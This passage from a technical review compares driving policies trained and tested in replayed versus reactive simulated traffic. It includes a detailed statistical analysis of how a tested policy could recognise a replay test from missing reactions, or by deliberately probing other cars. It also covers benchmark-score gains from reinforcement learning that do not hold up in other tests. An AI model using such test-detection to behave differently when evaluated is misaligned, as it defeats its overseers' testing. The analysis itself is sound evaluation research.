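The policy trained among IDM cars collided about 3.9 times as often among replayed cars as among IDM cars (the paper's text rounds this up to "over 4x"). Fu and colleagues believe it exploited the easier traffic. IDM cars stop for the tested car, so the policy had little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

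Part of the increase comes from the test, since replay is harder for both policies. Even the policy trained in replay collided 1.8 times as often there as among IDM cars. It is fairer to compare the two policies in the same replayed traffic. The IDM-trained policy collided 2.9 times as often there as the replay-trained one, and that difference can only come from training.

The replay-trained policy had fewer collisions than the IDM-trained one both in replay and among IDM cars, so the policies did not simply specialise in the traffic they trained in. The difference among IDM cars is small given that there were only three training runs, but there is no sign that training in replay made the policy worse at dealing with them.

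These policies drove crudely and travelled much farther than the human driver had. An imitation-trained policy in the same paper, with the same controls and tested among IDM cars, collided in only 4.6% of scenes. Waymax also counts every overlap as a collision, regardless of fault, so some of the 25% may be replayed cars hitting the tested car from behind. Such collisions are probably a small part of the total, because a car well ahead of the recorded driver's position is hard for the replayed cars behind it to reach.

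### What a policy learns from other cars' reactions

The method Fu and colleagues used, a deep Q-network, estimates how well each action turns out in each situation. With $o$ for what the policy observes, $a$ for an action, $r$ for the reward and $\gamma$ for a factor that discounts later rewards, the estimate approximates

$$Q_T(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; o_t = o,\; a_t = a\right],$$

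where the later actions are the best ones the policy knows. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. The training traffic $T$ determines the average, but it is not an input. After training, the policy is in effect a large lookup table from observations to actions, and the table stays the same when the traffic changes.

Suppose the tested car can pull out in front of an approaching car, and the two will collide unless the other driver brakes. Getting out early is worth 0.1 points and a collision costs 1. If the other driver brakes with probability $p$, pulling out is worth

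$$0.1p - (1-p),$$

which is positive if $p$ is above about 0.91. Among timid cars that brake 98% of the time, the policy learns to pull out. Among replayed cars, of which perhaps 60% happen to slow down at the right moment, it learns to wait. If the policy that learned to pull out then drives among the replayed cars, it crashes in 40% of these encounters. The policy that learned to wait loses a little time among the timid cars but has no crashes, which would explain the lopsided results in Waymax.

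The policies in Waymax had no reward for getting ahead, so they probably learned a weaker dependence on the traffic around them. Among IDM cars, both careful and careless actions mostly ended without a collision, so training did little to favour the careful ones.

Besides caution, replay may teach a policy to wait for gaps that the recording guarantees, a habit Yadav and Meisen describe. Replayed cars don't respond to the policy, so it cannot learn that edging forward makes some drivers brake, or that others refuse to yield. Neither replayed nor IDM traffic in Waymax would reliably expose this mistake, because IDM cars are also easy to drive among.

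### Training in both kinds of traffic

A policy can also train in a mixture of traffic types. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planner that later came out ahead in SMART traffic was trained. The planner, also called CaRL, learned from 500 million simulated steps in nuPlan scenes and was rewarded mainly for completing its route. Each scene had an equal chance of using replay or IDM traffic.

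In the pulling-out example, a policy that can't tell the two kinds of traffic apart would experience an average braking rate of 79%, below the 91% at which pulling out becomes worthwhile. It would learn to wait in both, so its results would change little between them. CaRL's results on Val14 also change little, from 91.3 in replay to 90.6 with IDM traffic.

Jaeger and colleagues ran other planners on the same scenes and concluded that imitation-trained ones have difficulty moving from replay to IDM traffic. Their breakdown gives the replay result first and the IDM result second:

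| Driver | Overall score | Collision component | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.5 → 80.3 | 98.8 → 85.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 → 92.1 | 98.1 → 97.9 | 92.1 → 90.3 |
| PLUTO (imitation with rules) | 92.6 → 89.7 | 97.9 → 97.1 | 93.0 → 86.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 → 82.7 | 95.9 → 93.1 | 94.2 → 85.9 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 → 76.1 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 90.7 → 77.2 |
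| CaRL | 91.3 → 90.6 | 97.4 → 97.1 | 94.4 → 91.3 |

The imitation-trained policies lose mostly progress. PlanTF gets stuck or falls behind among IDM cars, but its collision score is slightly better there, so it has not learned to drive recklessly and rely on others to make room. The traffic causes some of the lost progress, since Jaeger and colleagues note that IDM cars block the road, but CaRL and PDM-Closed lost only two or three points of progress in the same traffic.

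The imitators learned from recordings in which other drivers were reacting to the human in the recording vehicle, so Jaeger and colleagues' description of replay as the imitators' training setting is only loosely true. IDM traffic, with its gentle acceleration and odd merging, was new to these planners. Their losses are evidence that they depend on familiar traffic, but not that they depend on traffic that doesn't react.

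CaRL's small loss fits the idea that mixed training prevents dependence, but CaRL also differs from the imitators in how it learned and what it was rewarded for, so mixed training may not be the cause. Testing this would require one version trained only in replay and another trained only among IDM cars, and the paper reports neither.

Jaeger and colleagues do report a benefit of replay in training. For one version of CaRL, they changed the reward to match nuPlan's score more closely. Under the new reward, a policy could get stuck at standing still, because a car that never moves breaks no speed limit, drives comfortably and keeps its distance. Training in nuPlan overcame this problem, partly because the car starts each scene at the human's speed and partly because replayed cars can run into a car that stands still. The resulting policy scored 93.9 in replay and 93.1 with IDM traffic. In CARLA,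 a simulator whose traffic mostly reacts, early experiments with the same reward gave worse driving. So the false alarms that distort replay tests helped in training, because they penalised standing still. The same penalty could plausibly make a policy reluctant to brake on a real road, though Jaeger and colleagues did not test for that.

### The case for training in replay

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, argue that replay is the right place to train a certain kind of policy. Their small network learns by trial and error, but its reward is closeness to the recorded driver. At each step it earns

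$$r = 0.7\,\exp\left(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\right) + 0.3\,\exp\left(-\frac{|\Delta v|}{4}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is its distance from the recorded driver's position, $\kappa$ the distance the recorded driver covered in that step, and $\Delta v$ the difference in speed in metres per second. (A small constant keeps the formula from dividing by zero when the recorded driver stands still.) If the policy is off by exactly the distance the human covered in the step, the position term falls from 1 to 0.72.

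Such a reward works only if the recorded human path remains a sensible target. It does in replay, because the other cars don't react to the policy and the human's path still fits between them at every step. If they did react, the policy's deviations would change the traffic, and the human might then have driven differently.

The argument establishes that the recorded path is drivable in the replayed scene. But returning to that path may not be the right response once the policy has left it, because real drivers would have reacted to the departure. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is meaningful only near the recorded path, so they end an episode if the policy leaves the road, overlaps with anything or deviates too far from the human driver.

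The limit on deviation applies only when the policy's speed differs from the human's by more than 100% and the human is moving faster than 1 m/s. A policy that drives more than twice as fast as the human triggers it, but a slower one never does, because even stopping completely makes a difference of only 100%. Apart from the reward, only the overlap rule stops the policy from falling behind, because a replayed car that hits it from behind also ends the episode. Without the overlap rule, the policy scored 10 points lower in replay and 7 points lower with IDM traffic.

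DriveMLP nevertheless performs well in IDM traffic. When the traffic changed from replay to IDM, its score fell by 3.9 points on Val14 and 2.2 on Test14-hard, and rose by 0.7 on Test14, another standard set. The four imitation planners in the comparison lost between 6 and 11 points on each set. On Val14, DriveMLP scored 86.5 with IDM traffic, three points above the best of those four. Together with the Waymax results, this makes it unlikely that training in replay necessarily produces a policy that fails once other cars react.

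Canevaro and colleagues suggest that imitators have larger losses because they may learn to link certain arrangements of the surrounding cars to what the human driver does, and this link breaks when the cars start to react to the imitator. They suspect that learning by trial and error makes a policy rely more on its own motion and less on such patterns. As support, they cite the finding that information about the car's own speed and steering helps DriveMLP but hurts imitators.

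That evidence is indirect, because it concerns how a policy uses information about itself rather than the behaviour of others. The closest to a direct comparison comes from the same network trained by plain imitation, whose score on Val14 fell from 53.6 in replay to 32.4 with IDM traffic. On the other two sets, it scored two or three points higher with IDM traffic than in replay. It drove so badly on all three sets that these changes are hard to interpret.

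A reward for staying near the log also keeps a policy in situations where replay is most accurate, which may be why the training works. The drawback should appear in scenes where the policy cannot follow the human driver. On interPlan, whose edited scenes require unusual manoeuvres, DriveMLP loses its lead. It scored 37.1 on the official 80 scenes, against 49.3 for PLUTO without its rules, and 58.4 on a larger set of 335 scenes, against 61.8 for Flow Planner. The failures that Canevaro and colleagues illustrate include late braking and missed gaps. Missed gaps are to be expected from a policy that has never seen a driver respond to it, though other things could also explain these results.

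### Reactive and non-reactive training data

Training data can contain simulated traffic even if the policy itself never drives in a simulator. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, took real scenes, moved the recording vehicle off its path, and rendered what its cameras would have seen. In one version the other cars replayed the log, and in the other they followed IDM. The researchers used both to train GTRS-Dense, a planner that scores a fixed set of candidate paths and drives the best one. They tested two sizes of its image network on navhard, a difficult test set from NAVSIM's second version:

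| Simulated training data | Simulated scenes | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Replayed traffic | 141,000 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| IDM traffic | 120,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| IDM traffic, more data | 167,000 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

IDM traffic gave better results than replayed traffic from fewer scenes, which Tian and colleagues attribute to more realistic and varied interactions. But most of the benefit came from adding simulated data with either kind of traffic. Simulated data with replayed traffic added 5.4 points for the smaller network and 3.7 for the larger one, and switching to IDM traffic added only 0.7 and 1.1 more.

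The test also favours training with IDM, because navhard uses reactive IDM traffic. GTRS-Dense learns which candidate paths score well, and a merge that ends in a collision with a replayed car may be harmless if IDM controls that car. A planner that learned its scores in IDM traffic should predict them better in a test with IDM traffic, whether or not IDM is realistic. Repeating the comparison with a replay-based test would show how much of the small advantage comes from training and testing in the same kind of traffic.

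### Trained among copies of itself

In self-play, the other cars do react, but they all react as the policy itself would. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that imitated drivers in Boston and let copies of it practise on maps of Singapore. A penalty kept the policy from straying too far from the original imitator. The share of cars that reached their destination rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version of the policy.

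Most of that improvement has little to do with traffic. Failures in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In these tests the policy under test also controlled every moving vehicle, so the drop in collisions reflects better driving by the surrounding vehicles as well as by the car being scored. If all the copies had settled on a convention about who goes first that other drivers don't share, they would still score better on such a test.

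Cornelisse and colleagues put a single self-play car among replayed human traffic, where it had no copies of itself to cooperate with. Their policy caused fewer collisions there if it had also learned from a little human driving. Some of that difference could come from the test's bias rather than from dependence on copies, because a policy that drives more like a person also stays closer to the log, where replay produces fewer false alarms.

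### Gains that depend on the controller

Many developers now train planners directly on a benchmark's score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the resulting gains hold in other tests by comparing planners before and after reinforcement learning on NAVSIM's replay-based score or a close variant of it.

NAVSIM judges a single four-second plan. For a longer test, Zhu and colleagues used 288 difficult scenes in which the planner makes a new plan every half second. The other cars replayed the log throughout. In one version a controller steered the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM, and in the other the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said it would be. The last column comes from the official test of NAVSIM's second version, which uses IDM traffic. All figures are changes due to reinforcement learning, in points out of 100:

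| Planner | NAVSIM, single plan | Replanning, with controller | Replanning, exact placement | NAVSIM's second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +4.2 | +21.8 | −23.6 | −0.8 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +3.5 | +15.8 | −20.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen-Drive | +2.6 | +13.6 | −38.8 | +0.3 |
| NoRD | +10.8 | +18.6 | +15.6 | +7.9 |

Three planners' gains turn into large losses when the controller is removed. The traffic cannot be the reason, because both versions used the same replay. Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes after reinforcement learning with the controller, and in 111 without it. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of its plans included slowing down after the first half second, but by then a new plan, usually with a higher speed, had replaced the old one. One possible explanation from Zhu and colleagues, which they did not test in isolation, is that the controller had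 been smoothing out parts of the plans whose effects appear only when the car follows them exactly.

In NAVSIM's second version, only NoRD kept a clear gain, and the changes for the other three planners were too small to distinguish from zero. These results don't show that the IDM traffic was the cause, because the second version also uses different scenes and scores more aspects of driving, and the three planners lost heavily on a measure of whether consecutive plans fit together smoothly.

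The only direct comparison of replayed and reactive traffic is for another planner, Plan-R1, which learned from a modified version of nuPlan's score. Reinforcement learning raised its result on Val14 scenes by 3.4 points in replay and by 6.7 points with reactive IDM traffic.

### Why none of this requires recognising a test

Several of these policies could hardly have detected whether other cars react. Detecting a reaction takes memory, because it means comparing what another car was doing before and after the policy's own move. The policy of Wang and colleagues chooses each action from the current observation alone. CaRL receives a picture of the current scene marked with each car's speed, plus its own last action and measurements of its own motion. Jaeger and colleagues left out the other cars' past positions because CaRL drove well without them.

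A single picture can still contain a clue to the kind of traffic. nuPlan's IDM cars, for example, drive along the exact centre of their lanes, and people don't. CaRL's picture has two pixels per metre, so a typical human offset would be at the limit of its resolution, but a policy with sharper input could in principle tell the two kinds of traffic apart from one picture. The results don't require the policy to recognise the traffic, however. A fixed table that assigns an action to each picture, with no memory and no entry for "test", is enough to produce the extra collisions in Waymax, CaRL's steadiness and the imitators' loss of progress. It would also produce the reversals that Zhu and colleagues found, because removing the controller changes which situations the car gets into, and the table may hold bad actions for those situations.

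Some controllers infer their surroundings from experience and might adjust to replay after a few seconds, but a policy that merely depends on its training keeps driving as before. For example, Wang and colleagues took a policy that had learned to drive in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and ran it on a road in Boston without further training. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds.

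## What a tested car could infer from other drivers' reactions

The policies in the experiments above could depend on their training traffic without recognising that they are being tested. To recognise a replay test by its missing reactions, a policy needs evidence that other drivers are not reacting to it. There is a statistical limit on how much of this evidence a test can supply, and it applies to every policy because no network can extract more information from its inputs than they contain.

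The policy is either on a road, where other drivers respond to it, or in a replay, where they repeat a recording. The strength of the evidence for a replay is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the other drivers' observed movements in a replay divided by the probability of the same movements on a road. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a replay by ten.

### A car that follows the log learns nothing

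Suppose the tested car repeats its recorded path $\hat{x}$ exactly. The replay surrounds it with the recorded movements $\hat{z}$, which real drivers made around a car on that very path. The recording is therefore a fair sample of what the road would have shown, and

$$\frac{p(\hat{z} \mid \hat{x}, \text{replay})}{p(\hat{z} \mid \hat{x}, \text{road})} = 1.$$

The ratio stays at 1 however long the drive lasts and however clever the policy is.

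This result covers only other drivers' reactions, not other differences between the test and real driving. nuPlan's object positions, for example, are cleaner than those a moving car computes for itself. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added errors typical of live perception, UrbanDriver's score in reactive traffic fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The difference is therefore large enough to affect driving, and a policy could in principle detect it even while driving exactly as the recorded car did.

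### How the evidence grows with the deviation

Once the tested car departs from the log, real drivers would start to respond and replayed ones would not. Let $m$ be the acceleration a neighbouring car would have had without the deviation, and $r$ the amount by which a real driver would reduce it in response. Drivers vary, so the acceleration $y$ that the policy observes scatters around its expected value with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the scatter follows a bell curve, it centres on $m - r$ on the road and on $m$ in replay. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

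$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{replay}}(y)}{p_{\text{road}}(y)} = \frac{(y-m+r)^2 - (y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{r^2 + 2r(y-m)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In replay, $y - m$ averages zero, which leaves an expected value of

$$\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

for each independent observation. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and measure it in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and nats from independent observations add up. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses a similar simplification to estimate how strongly a self-driving car can influence each of its neighbours.

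For small deviations, the reaction is roughly proportional to the deviation. Since the formula squares the reaction, halving the deviation quarters the evidence.

With illustrative values of 0.8 m/s² for the expected reaction and 0.5 m/s² for the scatter, each observation gives 0.64 / 0.5 = 1.28 nats of evidence on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 requires 4.6 nats, or about four observations. If the expected reaction is 0.1 m/s², each observation gives 0.02 nats, and reaching the same odds takes about 230 observations.

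These are averages, and individual results vary a good deal by chance. After four observations averaging 1.28 nats each, the policy has a 56% chance of having reached odds of 100 to 1. It needs about ten observations for a 95% chance.

The formula also overstates how well a policy could recognise replay, because it assumes that the policy knows $m$. A real policy never sees the log, so it doesn't know what the recorded driver did. If the car behind keeps its speed while the tested car slows, the policy has to consider many things the recorded driver might have been doing in its place. Averaging over those possibilities makes replay harder to distinguish from real traffic.

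### How large real reactions are

Measurements suggest the illustrative figures are reasonable. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) fitted the IDM formula to 20 pairs of vehicles on German motorways and estimated how far the following driver's acceleration strayed from it. The typical error was between 0.16 and 0.39 m/s², depending on the driver and the statistical model. It was larger when one set of parameters had to cover all drivers, as it must when the policy meets an unfamiliar driver. With a scatter of 0.39 m/s², a missing reaction of 0.8 m/s² provides 2.1 nats of evidence instead of 1.28. City traffic is probably less regular than car-following on a motorway, so 0.5 m/s² seems a fair guess.

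The same fit can be used to estimate how strongly drivers react. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. Under the IDM formula with the fit's average parameters, the follower's acceleration falls by about 0.8 m/s² if the front car slows by 1.5 m/s, and by about 0.1 m/s² if the front car slows by 0.24 m/s. The two cases in the example therefore correspond to driving 10% and 1.6% slower than the car behind.

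Deciding what counts as an independent observation is harder. A driver who brakes slightly harder than predicted keeps doing so for a second or two, and the effect is detectable in the motorway data for about five seconds, so readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. With a single neighbour and one independent observation every five seconds, the four observations in the example take 15 to 20 seconds, and the 230 take about 19 minutes.

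*Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) reports that the errors tend to reverse between five and ten seconds later, so even readings five seconds apart are not quite independent. More importantly, the errors are so smooth that a model can predict most of each one from those just before it, which reduces the unpredictable part from 0.24 m/s² to less than 0.02. A driver who suddenly brakes therefore stands out sharply, as does one who should have braked and didn't, and the simple formula may understate the evidence from an abrupt manoeuvre. On the other hand, the formula treats the size and timing of the reaction as known, and real drivers differ in both. It is therefore useful for little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

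Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo measured something very close to this evidence for another purpose in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). They trained a network to predict a car's movements with and without knowledge of what a second car was about to do, and used the KL divergence between the two predictions as a measure of the second car's influence on the first. If the second car is the one being tested, the prediction made without its plan roughly describes a replay, where the first car's movements don't depend on that plan, and the prediction made with it describes real traffic.

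High scores were rare, and typically came from a car close behind another. Over more than eight million pairs, knowing one car's future path reduced the average error in predicting the other's by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. Most neighbouring cars would behave much the same whatever the tested car did, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about whether they can react.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used the same measure and got numbers that look very different. The divergence was above 10 nats for 48% of pairs in its standard set of scenes and for 73% in a set of interactive ones. Ten nats would mean odds of 22,000 to 1 from a single neighbour, which is hard to believe, and the method probably inflates the figure. The model of Tolstaya and colleagues predicts 15 seconds at five steps per second and, for any one predicted path, treats the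 errors at all 75 steps as independent. The model therefore counts 37.5 nats when a plan shifts the predicted path by one standard deviation throughout, but the same shift would count for only half a nat if the errors rose and fell together.

Strong interactions also appear to be uncommon in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) altered one car's path in recorded scenes and calculated how much this changed the predicted behaviour of the others. Fewer than 10% of the nuScenes scenes involved significant interaction.

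### Drivers who would not have reacted anyway

Some real drivers don't react either, because they are looking at a phone or have decided not to give way. Suppose that one driver in ten would have ignored the tested car. The likelihood ratio for a neighbour that shows no reaction is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{replay}}}{0.9\,p_{\text{reacting}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{replay}}} \le 10,$$

because an inattentive driver behaves just like a replayed one. However long the policy watches a single car, the odds can never rise by more than a factor of ten. To reach 100 to 1 it needs at least two cars that both fail to react, and their inattention has to be independent. Two drivers who both failed to see the tested car behind a parked lorry would count as little more than one.

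A policy can gather strong evidence that it is on a road much faster than it can gather strong evidence that it is in a replay. With the illustrative figures, four average observations of a replayed car give odds of 9.5 to 1 for replay, just under the cap. Four average observations of an attentive real driver give odds of about 150 to 1 for the road, because a replayed car is unlikely to brake at the right moments.

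An apparent reaction is also limited evidence that the tested car is on a real road, because it can be a coincidence. Tolstaya and colleagues show a scene in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down together for a traffic light, and their network treats one car as influencing the other. A replayed neighbour would slow for the recorded light in the same way and would look responsive. If one replayed car in twenty happens to brake just when a reaction is due, a single apparent reaction is at most about 20 times as likely on a real road as in a replay.

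The cap of ten to one no longer holds if the replayed car behind reaches the tested car and the simulator lets the scene continue. The replayed car then drives straight through the tested car, which even an inattentive driver could not do. The policy could recognise the test from this, but too late to change how it handled the collision.

### Prior odds, and a limit on behaviour

The evidence multiplies the policy's prior odds of being in a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), an analysis of tests for AI systems in general, describes a simple policy that switches its behaviour once the probability of being in a test passes a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and one drive in 1,000 is a test, the policy needs a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, which takes at least four unresponsive neighbours with a ratio of ten each. If half of all drives are tests, it needs a ratio of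 only 9, so one such neighbour is enough.

During development, the odds favour a simulation instead. A policy that has driven millions of simulated scenes and few real ones would be right to assume it was in a simulation before it had seen anything. To conclude otherwise, it would need evidence that it was on a real road, and such evidence accumulates quickly.

A further bound doesn't depend on thresholds or prior odds. Pinsker's inequality says that if $n$ independent observations carry an expected evidence of $D$ nats each, the probability of any outcome that depends on them can differ between the two settings by at most

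$$\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}} = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}.$$

The outcome can be anything the policy does in response, such as braking or changing lanes. *Quantifying Side-Channel Leakage in Public Metrology Releases* (2026), which applies the inequality to leaks from published measurement data, warns that it is loose. For bell curves the exact limit is easy to calculate. With a scatter of 0.5 m/s² and attentive drivers, the largest possible differences in percentage points are:

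| Expected reaction | Independent observations | Pinsker's limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 m/s² | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.8 m/s² | 1 | 80 | 58 |
| 0.8 m/s² | 3 | no limit | 83 |

For example, if a policy brakes in 5% of situations of some type on the road, three observations with an expected reaction of 0.1 m/s² can raise that rate to at most 19% in replay. If one driver in ten is inattentive, the exact limits shrink by a tenth. The missing reactions therefore cannot explain a large difference in behaviour between road and replay when the car stays near the log, but the bound allows almost any difference when the car strays far from it.

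The statistical bound applies to any change in behaviour that the missing reactions cause, whether or not the policy has any notion of a test. For example, a policy that speeds up because the car behind is getting close also behaves differently in replay. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that correlates with the test. He separates accidental dependence, which he calls fragility, from strategic dependence, but notes that the two look the same from within the test. This broad definition suits his argument about what tests can prove, but applied to driving, it would make a policy evaluation-aware merely for keeping clear of a tailgater. The bound can therefore rule out recognition in some cases but can never establish it.

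### NAVSIM: one plan and no second look

The test format determines how much of this evidence reaches the policy. In the original NAVSIM (Dauner et al.), none does, because the benchmark never calls the policy again after it returns its four-second plan. Before planning, the policy receives only real sensor data from the current moment and up to three earlier frames, which cover the previous 1.5 seconds.

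In NAVSIM, a human was driving the car in every frame the policy sees, so the car hasn't deviated from the recorded drive. The replayed cars may ignore the planned manoeuvre completely, but this happens only in the scoring program, where the policy can't see it. A policy therefore can't recognise a NAVSIM scene from missing reactions, though it could do so in some other way, for instance by having memorised the streets in the dataset.

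The drawback is that NAVSIM can't test how a policy negotiates with other drivers. Merging into dense traffic usually means edging over, watching whether the other driver makes room, and then continuing or backing off. A policy that never learns what the other driver did has to decide in advance whether to continue or back off. Dauner and colleagues note that this makes the task harder, since the plan has to be safe for the full four seconds.

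### What pseudo-simulation reveals

NAVSIM's second version tests the policy in two stages, a method Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation. The first stage works like the original, but with IDM traffic. The second stage tests the policy from several alternative positions that the car might have reached by the end of its four-second plan, but it does not simulate the consequences of the policy's own plan.

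Cao and colleagues prepare these positions before testing any policy. They space them around the point where the human driver ended up, every half metre up to two metres to each side and every five metres along the road. For each position, they take a matching motion history from a dataset of human driving and render the camera images from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The policy then produces another fixed four-second plan from each position. There are about 12 positions per scene, and those closest to where the first plan ended count most towards the score. A position half a metre from that endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one exactly on it.

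The second stage can show the policy some traffic that has already reacted. Cao and colleagues start it four seconds into the scene, partly so that the background cars have time to respond to the tested car's altered position. But those cars respond to driving that the policy didn't do. If the policy receives only the current images, it can't observe any reaction. If it also receives earlier frames, it can check whether the neighbouring cars responded plausibly to that earlier driving, which amounts to checking whether IDM cars behave like people. It still can't observe a response to its own moves, so it can't use the missing reactions of log replay to recognise the test in either stage.

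The rendered images are a more promising clue. Cao and colleagues gave real and rendered versions of the same first-stage views to LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real images. Its score for mapping the road and nearby vehicles fell from 46.0 with real images to 37.6 with rendered ones, so a network can clearly detect the difference. Its planning score hardly changed, from 62.3 to 61.0. When LTF had to start from the altered positions in the second stage, its mapping score stayed almost level at 36.9, but its planning score dropped to 44.2. Its trouble in that stage therefore came mainly from being in an unfamiliar position.

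Pseudo-simulation approximates a closed-loop test with less computation, as its designers intended. Across 83 planners, its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, and it called the planner 13 times per scene instead of 80. However, most of the 83 planners were variants of five designs, and a planner that relies on negotiation could well score differently in the two tests.

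### nuPlan's closed loop

In nuPlan's replay mode, the policy receives the last two seconds of everyone's movements before each new plan, so its input includes what happened after its own recent actions. If the policy brakes, its input a moment later shows whether the car behind has slowed.

Two seconds of history contain only about one independent observation of each neighbouring car. A planner that stores what it saw earlier could collect about three over the whole 15-second scene. CaRL could collect none, because it receives no history of the other cars. If the expected reaction were 0.8 m/s² throughout, three observations of one attentive neighbour would give odds of about 47 to 1 in favour of replay. If one driver in ten is inattentive, the odds would fall to about 8 to 1.

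Even that estimate is too high, because every scene starts with the tested car exactly on its recorded path. If the expected reaction instead grows steadily from zero to 0.8 m/s² by the end of the scene, the total evidence is about a third as large, and the odds stay below 4 to 1. A planner with no memory of earlier scenes also can't combine evidence across them.

Sharp manoeuvres make replay easier to detect. In the earlier braking example, the tested car slows at 3 m/s², and an attentive driver behind it would soon do the same. If the car behind does not slow, that single observation provides 18 nats of evidence. Inattention is then the only explanation other than replay, and the odds of replay immediately reach the cap of ten to one. The deviating paths that Zhang and colleagues selected for their benchmark would also make replay easy to detect, since most of them ended in a collision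 when the other cars followed the log.

A policy that imitates the logged driver well stays near the log, so it gets almost no evidence about whether it is in a replay. A policy that drives differently gets much more, especially in the scenes where its replay score is most likely to be wrong.

### Watching and probing

The policy could also provoke reactions on purpose, rather than only observing them while it drives normally. The evidence grows with the square of the expected reaction, so doubling that reaction quadruples the evidence. With the motorway parameters, braking at 1.5 m/s² for one second in front of a follower 20 metres back should be enough to produce the 0.8 m/s² reaction in the worked example.

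Engineers already design cars to probe in this way, though for a different reason. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a merging car estimates whether the other driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It makes a small manoeuvre to draw out a response, observes how the other driver's speed changes, and updates its estimate before it commits. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) compared probing with passive learning in simulated driving and found that probing gave better overall results. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), the car chooses actions during lane changes that reveal as much as possible about the other driver's preferences.

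All three methods assume there is a driver to learn about. In a log replay, the merging car would probe, see no response, and conclude that the other driver is aggressive, which is sensible given its three options. To conclude that it was in a replay, it would need a fourth option, "this car can't respond to anything", and a reason to track that possibility across several neighbouring cars. A learned policy could in principle form such a category without anyone designing it, but only if distinguishing unresponsive cars from aggressive drivers improved its results in training.

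Braking just to test the driver behind loses progress, annoys that driver and carries some risk on a real road. In replay, it can cause a collision that a real driver would have avoided. Such a test is worthwhile only if the policy gains something from knowing whether other cars react. Ordinary driving also provides this information without deliberate tests, because every stop for a pedestrian shows whether the car behind can brake.

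### Traffic that reacts imperfectly

Reactive traffic makes this tell much weaker, even if the reactions are poor. If simulated drivers brake 80% as hard as real ones, the missing part of the reaction is a fifth of what it is with non-reactive traffic, and each observation provides a twenty-fifth of the evidence. In the worked example, each observation would then give 0.05 nats, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 90 observations instead of four.

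Some simulated drivers may also fail to react at all, while the rest react normally. Suppose, again for illustration, that 14% of simulated drivers don't react, compared with 10% of real drivers. One unresponsive neighbour would then favour the simulation by only 1.4 to 1, and since most neighbours would react, the policy would need about 575 encounters on average to reach 100 to 1. nuPlan's reactive mode gives less protection against recognition, because its pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log, so the calculation for replay applies to them.

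However, learned traffic can introduce a stronger clue than the one it removes. The implausibly hard acceleration and braking that Zhang and colleagues counted is about 60 times as common in SMART traffic as in recorded traffic, so a single instance favours SMART traffic by about 60 to 1. That is stronger evidence than a single unresponsive neighbour could ever provide in replay. On a real road the contrast would be smaller, because errors in a car's own perception also make its neighbours appear to jump.

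## Controllers that identify their environment from experience

A learned policy might not use evidence about the traffic even when the scene contains it. Most experiments on whether controllers use such evidence come from robotics, where the problem is similar. An object's weight or a table's friction affects what a robot should do, but the robot usually has no sensor for either and must infer them from how things move when it acts.

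### Memory in place of unknown physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used only a simulator to train a robot arm to push a puck to a random spot on a table. They varied 95 physical quantities between attempts, including the mass of each part of the arm, the delay between actions and the puck's friction, which ranged over a factor of 50. The policy received none of these values. Its network had a memory that took in the current state and the policy's last action at every step, so it could in principle hold an estimate of how heavy or slippery the puck was.

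They then ran the policy on a real arm without further training and compared it with three others:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained with fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

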